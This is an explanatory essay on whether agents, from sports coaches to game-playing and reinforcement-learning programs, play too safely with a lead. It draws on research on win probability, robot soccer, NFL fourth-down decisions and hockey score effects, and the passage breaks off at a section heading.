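# Do AI systems play too safely when they are ahead?

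## When protecting a lead is right and when it is a mistake

In sport, games and trading, an agent that is ahead has to decide how much risk to keep taking. It can try to keep the rest of the contest uneventful, stop trying, or try to extend its lead. Fans often complain that coaches choose safety too readily and lose matches they had nearly won. Computer programs now play many of the same games, and language models (the programs behind chatbots) place bets and make trades, so they may make the same mistake. Whether playing safe is a mistake depends on how it affects the chance of winning, which can be calculated by hand for a simple enough game.

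A lead means being ahead on whatever decides the outcome, such as points, goals, material on a chessboard, poker chips, money or progress towards a finishing line. Win probability is the chance of winning from the present position, given the score, the time left and how both sides will play. A one-goal lead raises it only a little five minutes into a match, but a great deal with one minute to go. Variance measures how widely the possible results of a choice spread around their average. Coin tosses for £1 and £100 both average zero, but the £100 toss has far more variance. An agent is risk-averse if it prefers less variance at the same average result, risk-seeking if it prefers more, and risk-neutral if it has no preference.

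### Winning is a different goal from scoring

The choice that yields the most points on average is not always the one that wins most often. Early statistical work on American football recommended the choice that maximised expected points. In *Analytics, have some humility*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023) call that the wrong objective because a team plays to win. Newer models instead rank choices by estimated win probability.

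The two goals come apart because of variance. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, shows how for a game with many plays left, each independent of the others. The final margin then roughly follows a bell curve, and the chance of winning depends on a single ratio:

Z = expected final margin ÷ standard deviation of the final margin

The same reduction in risk can raise or lower a team's chance of winning, depending on how much expected margin the team gives up for it. Suppose a team expects to finish 4 points ahead, with a standard deviation of 8. Its Z, the expected margin divided by the standard deviation, is 0.5, and it wins about 69% of the time. If safer play lowers the expected margin by one point but cuts the standard deviation to 5, Z rises to 0.6 and the team wins about 73% of the time. If it lowers the expected margin by two points for the same cut in standard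 deviation, Z falls to 0.4 and the team wins only about 66% of the time.

Protecting a lead sometimes gives up no points on average. A basketball team that is ahead may have to choose between conceding one point for certain and taking a 50% chance of conceding two. Skinner argues that it should concede the one point, because the average is the same and a comeback becomes less likely. By the same reasoning, a team that expects to lose should accept more variance, even if that means giving up some points on average.

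McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, worked through the problem for a very simplified game of robot soccer. Their interest was practical, as they worked on a team of soccer-playing robots at Carnegie Mellon University. McMillen (2009), in *Thresholded-Rewards Decision Problems*, recalls that robots in the competition used to behave in the last minute exactly as they had in the first. At each time step of the simplified game, the team picks one of three plays. The balanced play has a 0.05 chance of scoring and a 0.05 chance of conceding, the offensive play 0.25 and 0.50, and the defensive play 0.01 and 0.02. Otherwise neither side scores in that step. The opponent never changes its behaviour.

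McMillen and Veloso use a "threshold function" to convert the final goal difference into a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value of a position is therefore the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. If a team wanted the best average goal difference instead, it would play balanced at every step, because balanced play averages zero goals per step, while offensive play loses a quarter of a goal and defensive play loses a hundredth.

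### Working backward from the final whistle

The way to find the best play is to start at the end. With one step left, the three plays have these values:

| Play | One goal up | Level | One goal down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Offensive | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Defensive | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.99 |

A team that is one goal up wins unless it concedes, in which case it draws. It should therefore defend, which gives it a 0.98 chance of winning, against 0.95 for balanced play and 0.50 for offensive play. A team that is one goal down needs a goal to avoid losing, so it should attack, even though offensive play is twice as likely to concede a goal as to score one.

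Now go back one step, to two steps left with the score level. If the team plays balanced, it takes the lead with chance 0.05 and will then defend, from a position worth 0.98. It falls behind with chance 0.05 and will then attack, from a position worth −0.75. The rest of the time it stays level, which is worth 0. The sum is

0.05 × 0.98 + 0.05 × (−0.75) + 0.90 × 0 = +0.0115.

The offensive play comes to −0.13 and the defensive play to −0.0052, so balanced is best. Under balanced play the two sides are exactly equal, and both alternatives are worse on average, but the team still has an edge of 0.0115 because it can adapt to the score later and its opponent cannot. The freedom to attack when behind accounts for 0.0100 of that edge, and defending when ahead accounts for the other 0.0015. Protecting a late lead is correct in this game, but it is a fairly small part of playing well.

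Repeating the backward step gives the best policy for a game of any length. McMillen and Veloso found that over 120 steps, this policy wins about 50% of games, loses 35% and draws 15%. A team that always plays balanced wins 44.2%, loses 44.2% and draws 11.6%. The best policy has a worse average goal difference than the balanced team because it sometimes picks plays that lose goals on average, and no available play gains them.

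However, the best policy does not defend every lead. It stays balanced while the lead is small and much time remains, and the lead at which it starts defending shrinks as the clock runs down. Switching from balanced to defensive play lowers the chance of scoring by 0.04 and the chance of conceding by 0.03, so defending is better only if another goal would help the team less than three quarters as much as a conceded goal would hurt it. Early on, a team that is one goal up has nearly as much to gain from a second goal as it has to lose from an equaliser. With one step left, a second goal would add nothing, while an equaliser would take away the win.

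The timing of a mistake also matters. McMillen forced the policy to play balanced at a single step, left it optimal at every other step, and measured the loss, which was far larger near the end of the game than near the beginning. In a related test on 60 randomly generated versions of the game, a team that ignored the score for the first 40 of 120 steps kept about 95% of the value of the best policy.

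### What happens when one number changes

Suppose that the defensive play concedes with chance 0.06 instead of 0.02, perhaps because a team that sits back lets its opponent settle near the goal. With one step left and a one-goal lead, defending is now worth 0.94, while balanced is still worth 0.95. Defending is now over-caution, which means choosing a safer action when an available riskier one gives a higher chance of winning, or a higher value on the agent's stated goal. The defensive play is still safer in the sense that the goal difference has a lower variance, about 0.07 per step against 0.10 under balanced, but the team wins one game fewer in every hundred. Critics make much the same criticism of the prevent defence, which American football coaches use to protect late leads.

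The opposite error is excess risk, which means taking a gamble when ahead that lowers the chance of winning or the value of the stated goal. A soccer team that attacked in this position would turn a near-certain win into an even chance of a win or a draw.

A slack move, by contrast, gives away margin without changing who wins, and the agent makes it because it is indifferent to the margin. If a team is three goals up with two steps left, all three plays are worth exactly 1, and McMillen marks such positions "don't care". The team may then concede twice and look careless, but it still wins, which was its only aim. Go programs trained only to win also make slack moves at the end of won games. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) explains that AlphaGo took no account of the final margin, so one winning position was as good as another.

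The soccer numbers are invented, and the opponent is a fixed set of probabilities. McMillen also tested the method in a richer simulation of capture the flag, a game in which two teams of five try to steal each other's flag. The simulation ran 3,000 games against each of six fixed opponents. Against a side with two attackers, one midfielder and two defenders, the adaptive team scored 1.24 points a game and conceded 1.53, yet it won 1,185 games and lost 946. A more defensive side also outscored the adaptive team, by 0.76 to 0.51, but again lost more games than it won. The adaptive team's wins tended to be narrower than its losses, as one would expect of a team that defends its leads and gambles when behind.

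The simulation also showed a drawback of changing plans that the simple game leaves out. Against the two-attacker side, the team achieved a value of 0.08, below the 0.13 predicted by the theory. In the theory, players switch plans instantly, but in the simulation they need time to reach their new positions. An agent that turns defensive as soon as it goes ahead therefore loses some value during the switch, in addition to what it gives up by defending.

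McMillen then changed the objective so that a win counted in proportion to its margin. Against the same two-attacker team, the best policy now never turned defensive when ahead. Its calculated average winning margin rose from 1.34 to 1.76 points, while its chance of winning minus its chance of losing fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Not turning defensive with a lead was a serious mistake under the original objective but the correct choice under this one.

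With real robots, the calculation favoured defence much more strongly. In twelve ten-minute games, an all-defence play cut the opponents' scoring from 3.5 goals a game against the team's normal play to 1.8, but the team itself scored nothing with it. From these figures, McMillen computed that the team should switch to all-out defence as soon as it led, whatever the margin or time left. This result is less certain than the others because it rests on a few dozen goals, three robots broke during the games, and McMillen could not test the resulting policy at length on the field.

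### Agents that learn by trial and error

McMillen and Veloso supply every probability in the soccer game, so a computer can solve it exactly. In most games these probabilities are unknown, and the agent must learn from experience. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error, and actions that led to more reward become more likely. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual aim as finding a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

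Reward here means a number that the designer chooses and training pushes the agent to increase, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the designer wants wins but rewards points, the agent will learn to collect points and will play worse when it has a lead, as in the soccer example.

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, training against copies of themselves. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts past versions of the agent among these copies and lists Go, chess and poker among the method's successes. Such an agent learns how to play with a lead against opponents about as strong as itself or slightly weaker, so its habits may not suit a much weaker or much stranger opponent.

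Standard reinforcement learning maximises an expected sum of rewards, which is an average, so it is risk-neutral about reward. The agent may still avoid risk in the game. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected reward is the probability of winning, and an agent that maximises it will defend a late lead for the same reason the soccer team does. Cautious play alone is therefore not a sign that the agent is risk-averse about reward.

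### Four questions about an agent with a lead

To judge whether an agent handled a lead well, we need to know its objective, whether it could see the score and the clock, what the best action was, and how much worse the agent's action was.

The right play can depend on the objective. In the original soccer game, with one step left and the score level, the balanced play is right if a draw counts as halfway between a win and a loss. If the team must win to stay in a tournament, a draw is as bad as a loss, and the team should attack, because the offensive play wins with chance 0.25 and the balanced play with chance 0.05. Rewards given during the game can also make it hard to tell why an agent plays safely. *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) describes a learning soccer agent that, when leading 1–0, dribbled slowly up the pitch and then stood on the ball. This protected the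 lead, but the agent also kept collecting small rewards while it delayed, which would have given it a reason to delay even if doing so did not protect the lead.

An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't tell when to stop being cautious. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a two-state game. The agent can stay put and earn nothing, or jump, which earns one point but lands it in a trap where it loses one point at every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last step. If the game lasts more than one step, an agent without access to the remaining time can't learn this plan. The best it can do is never jump, though an observer might well call that timid.

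In another of their games, a driver is stuck behind a queue of cars and can wait or overtake. Waiting gives a 50% chance of moving up one place. Overtaking gives an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a crash that ends the attempt. Agents with a clock learned to weigh the risk against the time and distance left, while agents without one learned worse strategies that varied between training runs.

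The score matters for a similar reason. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a running record of the reward collected so far, called "stock", to the agent's observations. This lets an agent pursue goals other than the highest average total reward, such as avoiding the worst outcomes or finishing near a target. For many such goals, no rule based only on the present state of the game, without the reward already collected, can be the best one. In the video game Pong, a single agent trained with stock could finish on a range of different scores as instructed.

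The best action is easy to identify in the soccer game, but in real contests analysts must estimate it, which is much harder. Brill and colleagues estimated win probability in American football from 229,635 plays, but those plays came from only 4,101 games. Because each game has just one winner, the plays carry far less information than their number suggests. When the researchers re-estimated their model on resampled data to see how much its recommendations changed, many decisions that analysts had presented as clear turned out to be uncertain. This uncertainty limits what anyone can say about the gap in win probability, or in the value of the stated goal, between the best action and the one the agent took. A charge of over-caution based on a gap of one percentage point requires estimates more precise than that.

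### Why comparing leaders with trailers is not enough

Simply comparing how agents behave, or how often they win, when they are ahead and when they are behind can mislead because of a selection effect: those who are ahead differ from those who are behind in other ways, such as skill or earlier risk-taking. Imagine a hundred gamblers, of whom fifty never bet and fifty always stake £10 on a coin toss. After one round, about twenty-five are ahead, all of them habitual bettors. In the next round, all the leaders will bet, compared with about a third of the other gamblers. A careless observer will conclude that winning made the leaders bold, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

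Skill causes the same problem in sport, because better teams are ahead more often. One remedy is to look only at close games. In 2011 Jonah Berger and Devin Pope reported that NBA basketball teams were 5.8 to 8.0 percentage points more likely to win if they were slightly behind at half-time than if they were slightly ahead. They suggested that players treat the opponent's score as a reference point, the level from which a person judges gains and losses, and work harder when they are just below it. If so, a narrow lead would itself make a team less likely to win.

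In *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2020) repeated the comparison in four sports. They estimated how much the chance of winning jumps between teams just behind and teams just ahead. These teams should be about equally skilled, and the researchers tested whether they were. They found an effect of 8.3 percentage points in the NBA seasons that Berger and Pope had studied, but no significant effect in other NBA seasons, college basketball, women's professional basketball, Australian football, American football or rugby. The pooled effect was 1.2 percentage points, which was not significantly different from zero.

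Whether a narrow half-time lead lowers a team's chance of winning is not settled. Pipke's *Sometimes Losing Leads to Winning* used 546,628 professional games and found the effect again in American basketball of the late 1960s and early 1970s, and in leagues outside the United States long after the original study. Even if Pipke is right, half-time scores cannot show whether the leading team plays too safely, the leading team eases off, or the opponent tries harder.

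## American football coaches with a lead

A leading team in American football has three well-known ways to play safe. The team with the ball, called the offence, has four plays, or downs, to move it ten yards. If it succeeds, it earns a first down, which means four more plays. If it carries the ball over the opponent's goal line, it scores a touchdown, usually worth seven points including the extra kick that follows.

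If the offence is still short after three plays, the coach has to decide what to do on fourth down. The team can "go for it", using its last play to try for the remaining yards. If it fails, the opponent takes over at that spot. The team can instead try a field goal, a kick between the posts worth three points, or punt, a long kick that gives the ball away but leaves the opponent much further from scoring. Punting is the cautious choice because the team gives up its chance of keeping the ball to avoid losing it in a bad place.

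A leading team can also run with the ball instead of passing it. The clock usually keeps going after a run but stops when nobody catches a pass, so running leaves the opponent less time to catch up. When the opponent has the ball, the leading team can use a prevent defence, which places extra defenders far back. The defenders allow short gains, which use up time, to stop the opponent from scoring a touchdown on one long play.

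Researchers have studied fourth down far more than the other two, probably because the choice is so easy to see in the records.

### What caution on fourth down costs

The best-known study is *Do Firms Maximize?* by the economist Romer (2005), which used 732 games from three seasons of the National Football League (NFL), the main professional league. Romer estimated how many points having the ball is worth, on average, at each place on the field, and used this to estimate the average value of kicking and of going for it. Teams went for it so rarely that he had to estimate their chances of success from third-down plays.

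In the first quarters of these games, Romer found 1,068 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average. Teams kicked on 959 of them. They went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 fourth downs where kicking was better.

One of Romer's examples is a team that needs one yard, early in the game, between 35 and 40 yards from the opponent's goal line. If it punts, it wins about 51% of the time. If it goes for it, it succeeds 64% of the time and then has a 57% chance of winning. If it fails, its chance falls to 47%. Going for it is therefore worth

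0.64 × 57% + 0.36 × 47% ≈ 53%.

The punt costs about two percentage points, and teams in this position kicked about half the time.

Romer measured most choices in points, although a team's aim is to win. He checked whether this mattered early in a game and found that three extra points raised the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points and seven extra points raised it by 16.2. A touchdown therefore added 2.4 times as much to the chance of winning as a field goal, close to the ratio of seven to three, so expected points were a good guide. They are not a good guide late in a game. Romer kept to the first quarter partly for this reason and partly to avoid the complications that arise when one team is well ahead. His main result is therefore limited evidence of how coaches handle a lead.

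He did make a rough check of the later quarters. Teams went for it on 966 of the 3,555 fourth downs where they should have according to the first-quarter analysis. Teams that were at least four points behind but still had a realistic chance faced 1,147 of these fourth downs and went for it on 596, or 52%. In the other 2,408 cases, teams went for it 370 times, or about 15%. Those cases include leading teams, but also level teams, teams that were only just behind and teams with almost no hope. The first-quarter analysis also leaves out the score and the clock, so a leading team that departed from it may have been right to do so.

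Romer estimated that better fourth-down choices throughout the game would raise a team's chance of winning by about 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons.

### Whether caution grows with the lead

Teams that go for it differ from teams that kick. They may have a better offence, for example, or be desperate. To account for this, Yam and Lopez, in *Quantifying the causal effects of conservative fourth down decision making*, paired plays on which a team kicked with similar plays on which a team went for it. The plays in a pair had similar win probabilities, times on the clock and yards to go, and the teams were about equally likely to go for it. The pairs came from roughly 13,000 plays on which a *New York Times* model favoured going for it, though teams did so only about 35% of the time.

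In one pair, both teams were tied in the first quarter and needed two yards for a first down, a little over 30 yards from the opponent's goal line. Atlanta punted, and its win probability fell by 2.4 percentage points. New England went for it, and its win probability rose by 8.5 points. One pair is not proof, since New England might have failed, but the average over many pairs estimates how much win probability teams gave up by kicking. The median team gave up a total of about 4.2 wins, apparently over all the seasons studied, with teams ranging from 1.8 for New Orleans to 6.4 for Kansas City. The median is about 0.4 wins a year, close to Romer's figure. The total combines leading, tied and trailing teams, so it cannot show whether teams grow more cautious with a lead.

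Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, inferred coaches' attitudes to risk from their fourth-down decisions in the 2014 to 2022 seasons. Their method treats a coach as ranking the possible results of each choice from worst to best. A very cautious coach compares the choices by a result near the bottom of each ranking, say a fifth of the way up, and a bold coach by a result near the top. With four yards to go at the 38-yard line, a coach who looks near the bottom will punt, one who looks somewhat higher will try a field goal, and one who looks higher still will go for it. The researchers found the point in the ranking that matched the most decisions, then did the same for the recommendations of the 4th Down Bot, a win-probability model.

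Coaches' decisions were more cautious than the model's at virtually every level of win probability. The gap was widest for teams that were unlikely to win and had the ball in their own half of the field. It nearly disappeared when teams were far behind late in the game. Among teams with a win probability above 80%, coaches were about as cautious in the fourth quarter as in the first three. Coaches seem too cautious by the model's standard whether or not they have a lead, and there is no sign that a lead makes them more so.

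One weakness of this evidence is that a high win probability is not quite the same as a lead. The estimates also take account of the betting odds before the game, so a strong favourite can have a high win probability while the score is level. Extra caution would also be hard to detect in a coach's own half if he already punts on nearly every fourth down there, because he can't punt much more often when he goes ahead.

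### A punt with a lead

Near the end of a game, a single first down may be enough for the leading team to run out the clock. George Mason University's *From punts to proof* (2024) recounts how New England's coach, Bill Belichick, went for it on fourth down deep in his own territory while leading Indianapolis late in a 2009 game. A first down would have won the game, but the attempt failed and Indianapolis won.

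The calculation is simple when a first down ends the game. A team that goes for it can lose only if the attempt fails and the opponent then scores, so

chance of losing = chance of failing × opponent's chance of winning after a failure.

Suppose the team needs one yard and makes it 64% of the time, as in Romer's data, and the opponent wins half the time after a failure. Going for it then loses 0.36 × 50% = 18% of games, so a punt is better only if it cuts the opponent's chance of winning to below 18%. With five yards to go, the success rate in Romer's data is 44%, and the threshold rises to 28%. In general, a punt is better only if it reduces the opponent's chance by a larger fraction than the team's chance of making the first down. The 50% is an assumption, but the rule holds for any figure.

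In December 2022, the Las Vegas Raiders were narrowly ahead of the Los Angeles Rams late in the game and punted on fourth down. Brill and colleagues estimate that going for it would have raised the Raiders' chance of winning by 2.9 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 5. If the estimate is right, the punt was modestly over-cautious. It became notorious because the Rams then went 98 yards to score and win, but the result of one drive is very weak evidence about whether the decision was right.

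### How far to trust the models

The main objection to this kind of research, illustrated by the width of that interval, is that win-probability models rest on far fewer independent results than plays. Brill and colleagues conclude from a simulation that the data are worth only about half as many independent plays as they contain. The models also have to account for the score, time, ball position, remaining timeouts and team strength, all of which affect one another, and many combinations have few comparable games to learn from.

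Brill and colleagues refitted their model 101 times on resampled data and counted how often each choice came out best. In a 2023 game, New England was four points behind in the third quarter and needed three yards, close to the opponent's goal line. A widely followed public model rated going for it as a "strong" choice, worth 3.6 percentage points. Brill and colleagues estimated the gain at 1.1 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 5, and the field goal came out best in 44% of their refitted models.

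They treated a recommendation as confident if at least 83% of the refitted models agreed with it, and as uncertain if fewer than 67% did. Across all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, 48% of recommendations were confident and 27% were uncertain. The estimated gain from the best choice was below one percentage point on 44% of plays. They argue that analysts should not criticise a coach for ignoring an uncertain recommendation, however large the estimated gain.

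Refitting cannot reveal an error that all the refitted models share. The public data round distances to whole yards, so a team that needs two inches and one that needs almost two yards can both appear to need one yard. Teams also tend to go for it when they have good reason to expect success, so their success rate overstates how often other teams would succeed. Sandholtz and colleagues cite research showing that both problems make the models' advice too bold, so coaches may be less cautious than they appear.

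I would not dismiss the charge of over-caution on these grounds, though.

When Brill and colleagues counted only plays with a confident recommendation, coaches chose correctly on 91% of those where they should have kicked, but only 49% of those where they should have gone for it. These figures cover all scores, not just plays by leading teams. The researchers also found that coaches take almost no account of which team is the favourite, although favourites should sometimes be bolder, for example late in close games.

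### Running out the clock

Teams change how they play when they lead. *How NFL teams use the game clock* (NFL Football Operations, 2021) covers first-down plays from 2006 to 2021. Towards the end of the third quarter, leading teams begin to run more and trailing teams begin to pass more. Late in games, leading teams run on close to 90% of first downs. Over the whole fourth quarter, they run 65% of the time when ahead by one score (up to eight points) and 75% of the time when ahead by two.

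The teams with the larger lead also move the ball less well:

| Average drive in the fourth quarter | Ahead by one score | Ahead by two scores |
|---|---|---|
| First downs gained | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Net yards | 24.8 | 19.9 |
| Drives that end after three plays without a first down | 36% | 45% |
| Time used (minutes:seconds) | 2:36 | 2:22 |

The last row is a little surprising, since these teams run to use up time. A team that runs on every play uses more time per play, but it may have fewer plays if the opponent expects a run. The table does not show that these teams run too much, because a short drive is much less risky for a team two scores ahead than for a team one score ahead, and the figures don't measure how either choice affects the chance of winning.

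Winning teams run more, but that doesn't show that running wins games either. *Footballonomics* (2016) warns that the causation may be reversed, since teams run more once they are ahead. To judge the tactic, researchers would have to compare teams that had the same lead, time remaining and field position but made different choices, as Yam and Lopez did for fourth down.

### The prevent defence

No one appears to have published a measurement of how the prevent defence affects the chance of winning, so the debate rests mostly on impressions. In the newspaper column *Ask Farmer*, a reader complains that the tactic more often than not prevents the team using it from winning. John Madden, a Hall of Fame coach, replied that people notice it only when it fails, and guessed that teams using it win a high percentage of the time. He still disliked it because he thought it made players too conservative.

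Madden's guess is probably right, but it doesn't show whether the prevent defence helps. Teams use it when they are ahead with little time left, and most such teams would win with any defence. Suppose they win 95% of the time with their normal defence and 92% with the prevent. The prevent would then succeed in 92 games out of 100 but lose three more than the normal defence would. If the figures were reversed, it would save three games, and fans would still see five defeats. As in the soccer calculation, the answer depends on how much the safer play reduces the risk of a quick score and how much it helps the opponent in other ways. Nobody seems to have measured either for the prevent defence.

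### Why blown leads mislead

Football teams lose many leads, and fans remember them. In *A Paradox of Blown Leads*, Pipping and Wyner (2025) simulated 10,000 games between equal teams and recorded the highest win probability the eventual loser reached in each game. In half the games, it was 66% or more. The equivalent figure for 645 real NFL games between closely matched teams was 67%.

In half of games between evenly matched teams, the loser will at some point have had a two-thirds chance of winning, even if neither team plays badly or becomes timid. Suppose a team starts with a 50% chance of winning and its win probability moves in small steps. To win, it must at some point pass two thirds. Teams that reach two thirds go on to win two thirds of the time, so 75% of teams must reach it, because two thirds of 75% is 50%. The other third of those teams, or 25% of all teams, reach it and lose.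 Either side can be the one that loses, so this happens in 50% of games.

Philadelphia, for example, lost the 2023 Super Bowl, the league's championship game, after its win probability peaked at 78.4%. According to Pipping and Wyner, the loser of an even game will have reached 78.4% at some point about 25 to 30% of the time. That is higher than the 21.6% chance of losing from that one position.

Comparisons between teams are also hard to interpret. RotoWire's *NFL Teams That Blow the Most 4th-Quarter Leads* reports that since 2000 New England has lost 6.5% of the games it led in the fourth quarter, against 23.4% for Washington. But New England was a much better team for most of that time and probably had larger leads, so we can't attribute the difference to how the two teams protected them.

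### Blame or misjudged risk

Coaches might be too cautious because they misjudge the odds, or because they care about something besides winning, most obviously their jobs. Marginal Revolution's *Do football teams punt too much?* (2004) points out that everyone sees a failed attempt, but nobody sees the first down a team would have made had it not punted. A coach who wants to keep his job may therefore prefer to punt. Yam and Lopez quote Bill Cowher, a former head coach, who said that a failed gamble that loses a game is something "a head coach has to live with, not the professor". Sandholtz, in BYU's *Risk it or kick it?*, also mentions the coach's reputation with owners, managers and fans.

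Such motives would have to be strong. In Romer's one-yard example, a successful attempt raises the chance of winning by six percentage points compared with punting, and a failed one lowers it by four. Since success is also more likely, a coach would have to weigh a fall in win probability roughly three times as heavily as an equal rise to find the two choices equally good. Romer thought misjudgement could also explain the pattern, because coaches rely on experience and intuition and may remember failed attempts more vividly than successful ones.

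Romer proposed a way to tell the explanations apart. If coaches dislike the risk, their behaviour should stay the same, but if they misjudge it, better data and analysis should gradually change what they do. At first, their behaviour changed little. The Sports Economist's *Rational Irrationality in Professional Football* notes that teams went for it on fourth down an average of 15.1 times a season in 2001, and less often in 2005, after Romer's work had become known.

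Since then coaches have become much more willing to go for it on fourth down. According to PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*, teams averaged a record 30.75 attempts in the 2025 season, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. Fox Sports reports that with one yard to go, teams went for it 42% of the time in 2014 and 71% in 2024. After hiring a specialist in game management, the Los Angeles Rams went for it on 32.5% of their fourth downs in the 2025 season, up from 21.6% the year before, according to the team's *Why Sean McVay has been more aggressive than ever on fourth downs*.

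More fourth-down attempts do not always mean better decisions. Seattle made the fewest attempts of any team from 2021 to 2025, yet its choices agreed with PFF's model 79.8% of the time, the second-highest rate in the league. Buffalo had the highest rate, at 81.2%, and Dallas the lowest, at 71.6%. Punts have also become rarer for reasons other than bolder coaching. Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* mentions new kickoff rules that let teams start closer to the opponent's goal line, and kickers who can score from further away.

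By Romer's test, the change supports misjudgement as the explanation. The test is not decisive, however, because what coaches are blamed for can also change. When most coaches punted, a coach who went for it and failed stood out. Now that broadcasters show win probabilities on screen and other coaches go for it, a coach may attract more criticism for punting. A coach who cared only about keeping his job would then become bolder too. The league-wide counts also combine leading and trailing teams, so they do not show whether coaches have become bolder when ahead.

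## Hockey, basketball and soccer teams after going ahead

An ice hockey team that falls behind usually still loses, but it tends to have more of the puck and take more of the shots for the rest of the game. Analysts call such changes in play "score effects". In the National Hockey League (NHL), the main North American league, trailing teams take 25% more shots than leading teams but score only 1% more goals, according to *Score Effects by Pressure* (McCurdy, 2017).

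Many fans conclude that leading teams needlessly lose games by sitting back, which means attacking less and keeping more players near their own goal. The Living Fossils, an online newsletter, repeats the saying that a two-goal lead is the worst lead in hockey, and advises teams to play as if they were tied or losing. The extra shots that opponents take don't justify that advice on their own, because a team trying to win may reasonably allow many poor shots if that prevents a few good ones.

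### What hockey teams do with a lead

The score affects shots much more than it affects goals. Evolving-Hockey's *Score Adjustments*, which uses McCurdy's method, corrects for score effects by giving each event a weight. A home team's shot on goal counts as 0.915 when the team is one goal down and 1.037 when it is one goal up, a difference of 13%. For goals, the site uses one weight for all deficits and another for all leads, and the two differ by only 5%.

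Coaches also use different players when their team is ahead, but McCurdy estimated that this explains only about a tenth of the effect on shots. To measure the rest of the effect, *Score Sequencing* (McCurdy, 2020) analysed 122,589 minutes of play with five skaters on each side. The model accounted for which players were on the ice, the minute of the game and the order in which the teams had scored. It measured how threatening each team's attack was by weighting each shot by how often shots from the same place go in.

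Leading teams changed how they played more than trailing teams did. By the end of the third and last period, teams that had led 2–0 and then conceded were about 30% less threatening than the league average. Teams that had pulled a goal back from 2–0 down were 10 to 15% more threatening than average throughout the second period, but their attack also weakened in the third. Most teams attacked less in the minutes after they scored, while teams that conceded barely changed unless the goal put them behind in the third period.

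Whether sitting back is a mistake depends on how much it weakens the opponent's attack as well as the leader's own. Suppose that two equal teams have ten minutes left, and that each would normally score 0.45 goals in that time, close to the NHL average. If goals come at random and each team wins half of the games that go to overtime, a team that is one goal up has these chances of winning:

| What the leading team does | Chance of winning |
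|---|---|
| Plays normally | 84.8% |
| Sits back: its own scoring falls by 30%, the opponent's is unchanged | 83.0% |
| Sits back: its own scoring falls by 30%, the opponent's by 10% | 84.7% |
| Sits back: its own scoring falls by 30%, the opponent's by 15% | 85.6% |

The leader can give up 30% of its own scoring and still break even if the opponent's scoring falls by a little over 10%. We can't tell from McCurdy's figures which row is closest to the truth, because they don't show how much the trailing teams would have scored if the leaders had kept attacking.

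Teams that are level, rather than ahead, make one apparent mistake in the data. A team that equalises late in the third period immediately becomes 10 to 15% less threatening, even though another goal would help it. But the league's points system gives it a good reason to be careful. A win is worth two points and an overtime loss is worth one, so two level teams share three points if they reach overtime, but only two if one of them wins before then.

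### Who scores next

If leaders play too safely or relax, their opponents should be more likely to score next. Merritt and Clauset (2013), in *Scoring dynamics across professional team sports*, tested this with about 1.28 million scoring events from professional basketball, professional hockey, and professional and college American football. The leader's chance of scoring next rose by about 0.2 percentage points for each point of lead in professional football, and by about 0.5 in college football. In hockey, the leader's chance also rose with the size of the lead.

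Only in the NBA did it fall. Gabel and Redner (2011), in *Random Walk Picture of Basketball Scoring*, had already found this in 6,087 games. They estimated the leader's chance of scoring next as

0.5 − 0.0022 × lead in points,

so a team that is 10 points ahead scores next 47.8% of the time.

Merritt and Clauset explain the rise in football and hockey by differences in skill, which is the selection effect again. If half of all games are even, and in the rest one team makes 70% of the scores, the team that scores first will also score next 54% of the time on average. A team that makes the first two scores will make the third 57% of the time. The percentage rises even if neither team changes how it plays in response to the score, because a bigger lead is better evidence that the leader is the stronger team.

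Peel and Clauset (2015), in *Predicting sports scoring dynamics with restoration and anti-persistence*, simulated games in which the score had no effect on who scored next. They replayed real games as tosses of a weighted coin, with the weight set by each team's share of the scores in that game. Leaders were still more likely to score next in all four sports. The real patterns differed from the simulated ones, which Peel and Clauset took as a sign that the score does affect play. However, the simulation probably exaggerates differences in skill, because a hockey team that scores four of the six goals by luck gets a coin that favours it by two to one.

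Merritt and Clauset found that hockey teams in the lead are more likely to score next, while McCurdy found that trailing teams score slightly more. Skill may also explain this difference. Another likely reason is that trailing teams often take off their goalkeeper near the end, and the leaders then score into an empty net. Merritt and Clauset count those goals, but McCurdy's 2020 analysis leaves them out.

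Differences in skill can't explain the NBA pattern, because they would make the leading team more likely to score next, not less. Basketball's possession rule explains part of the pattern. After a basket, the other team gets the ball, so the same team scores again only 34.8% of the time. A leading team is more likely than its opponent to have scored last, so it is also more likely to be without the ball.

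Merritt and Clauset reject this explanation because possession also changes after a score in American football, where leaders are more likely to score next. But football teams alternate scores much less than basketball teams do. In *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015) put the chance that the same team scores again at 46% in professional football and 51% in college football, against 36% in the NBA. A rough calculation suggests that between equal teams, the NBA's alternation would lower the leader's chance of scoring next by about 0.2 percentage points per point of lead, which matches the observed effect. Differences in skill should cancel much of that drop, so something else probably contributes too.

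Gabel and Redner suggest that leaders coast while trailing teams play with more urgency. Merritt and Clauset doubt this, because coasting should also appear in the other sports. Their objection is fairly weak, since larger differences in skill could hide coasting in those sports. They think a more likely explanation is that basketball coaches rest their best players when comfortably ahead and bring them back when the lead shrinks, which is harder to do in football or hockey. They did not test this idea. If it is right, leading teams are giving up some of their margin to keep players fresh and uninjured, and they may lose very few games as a result.

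### How often a lead disappears by chance

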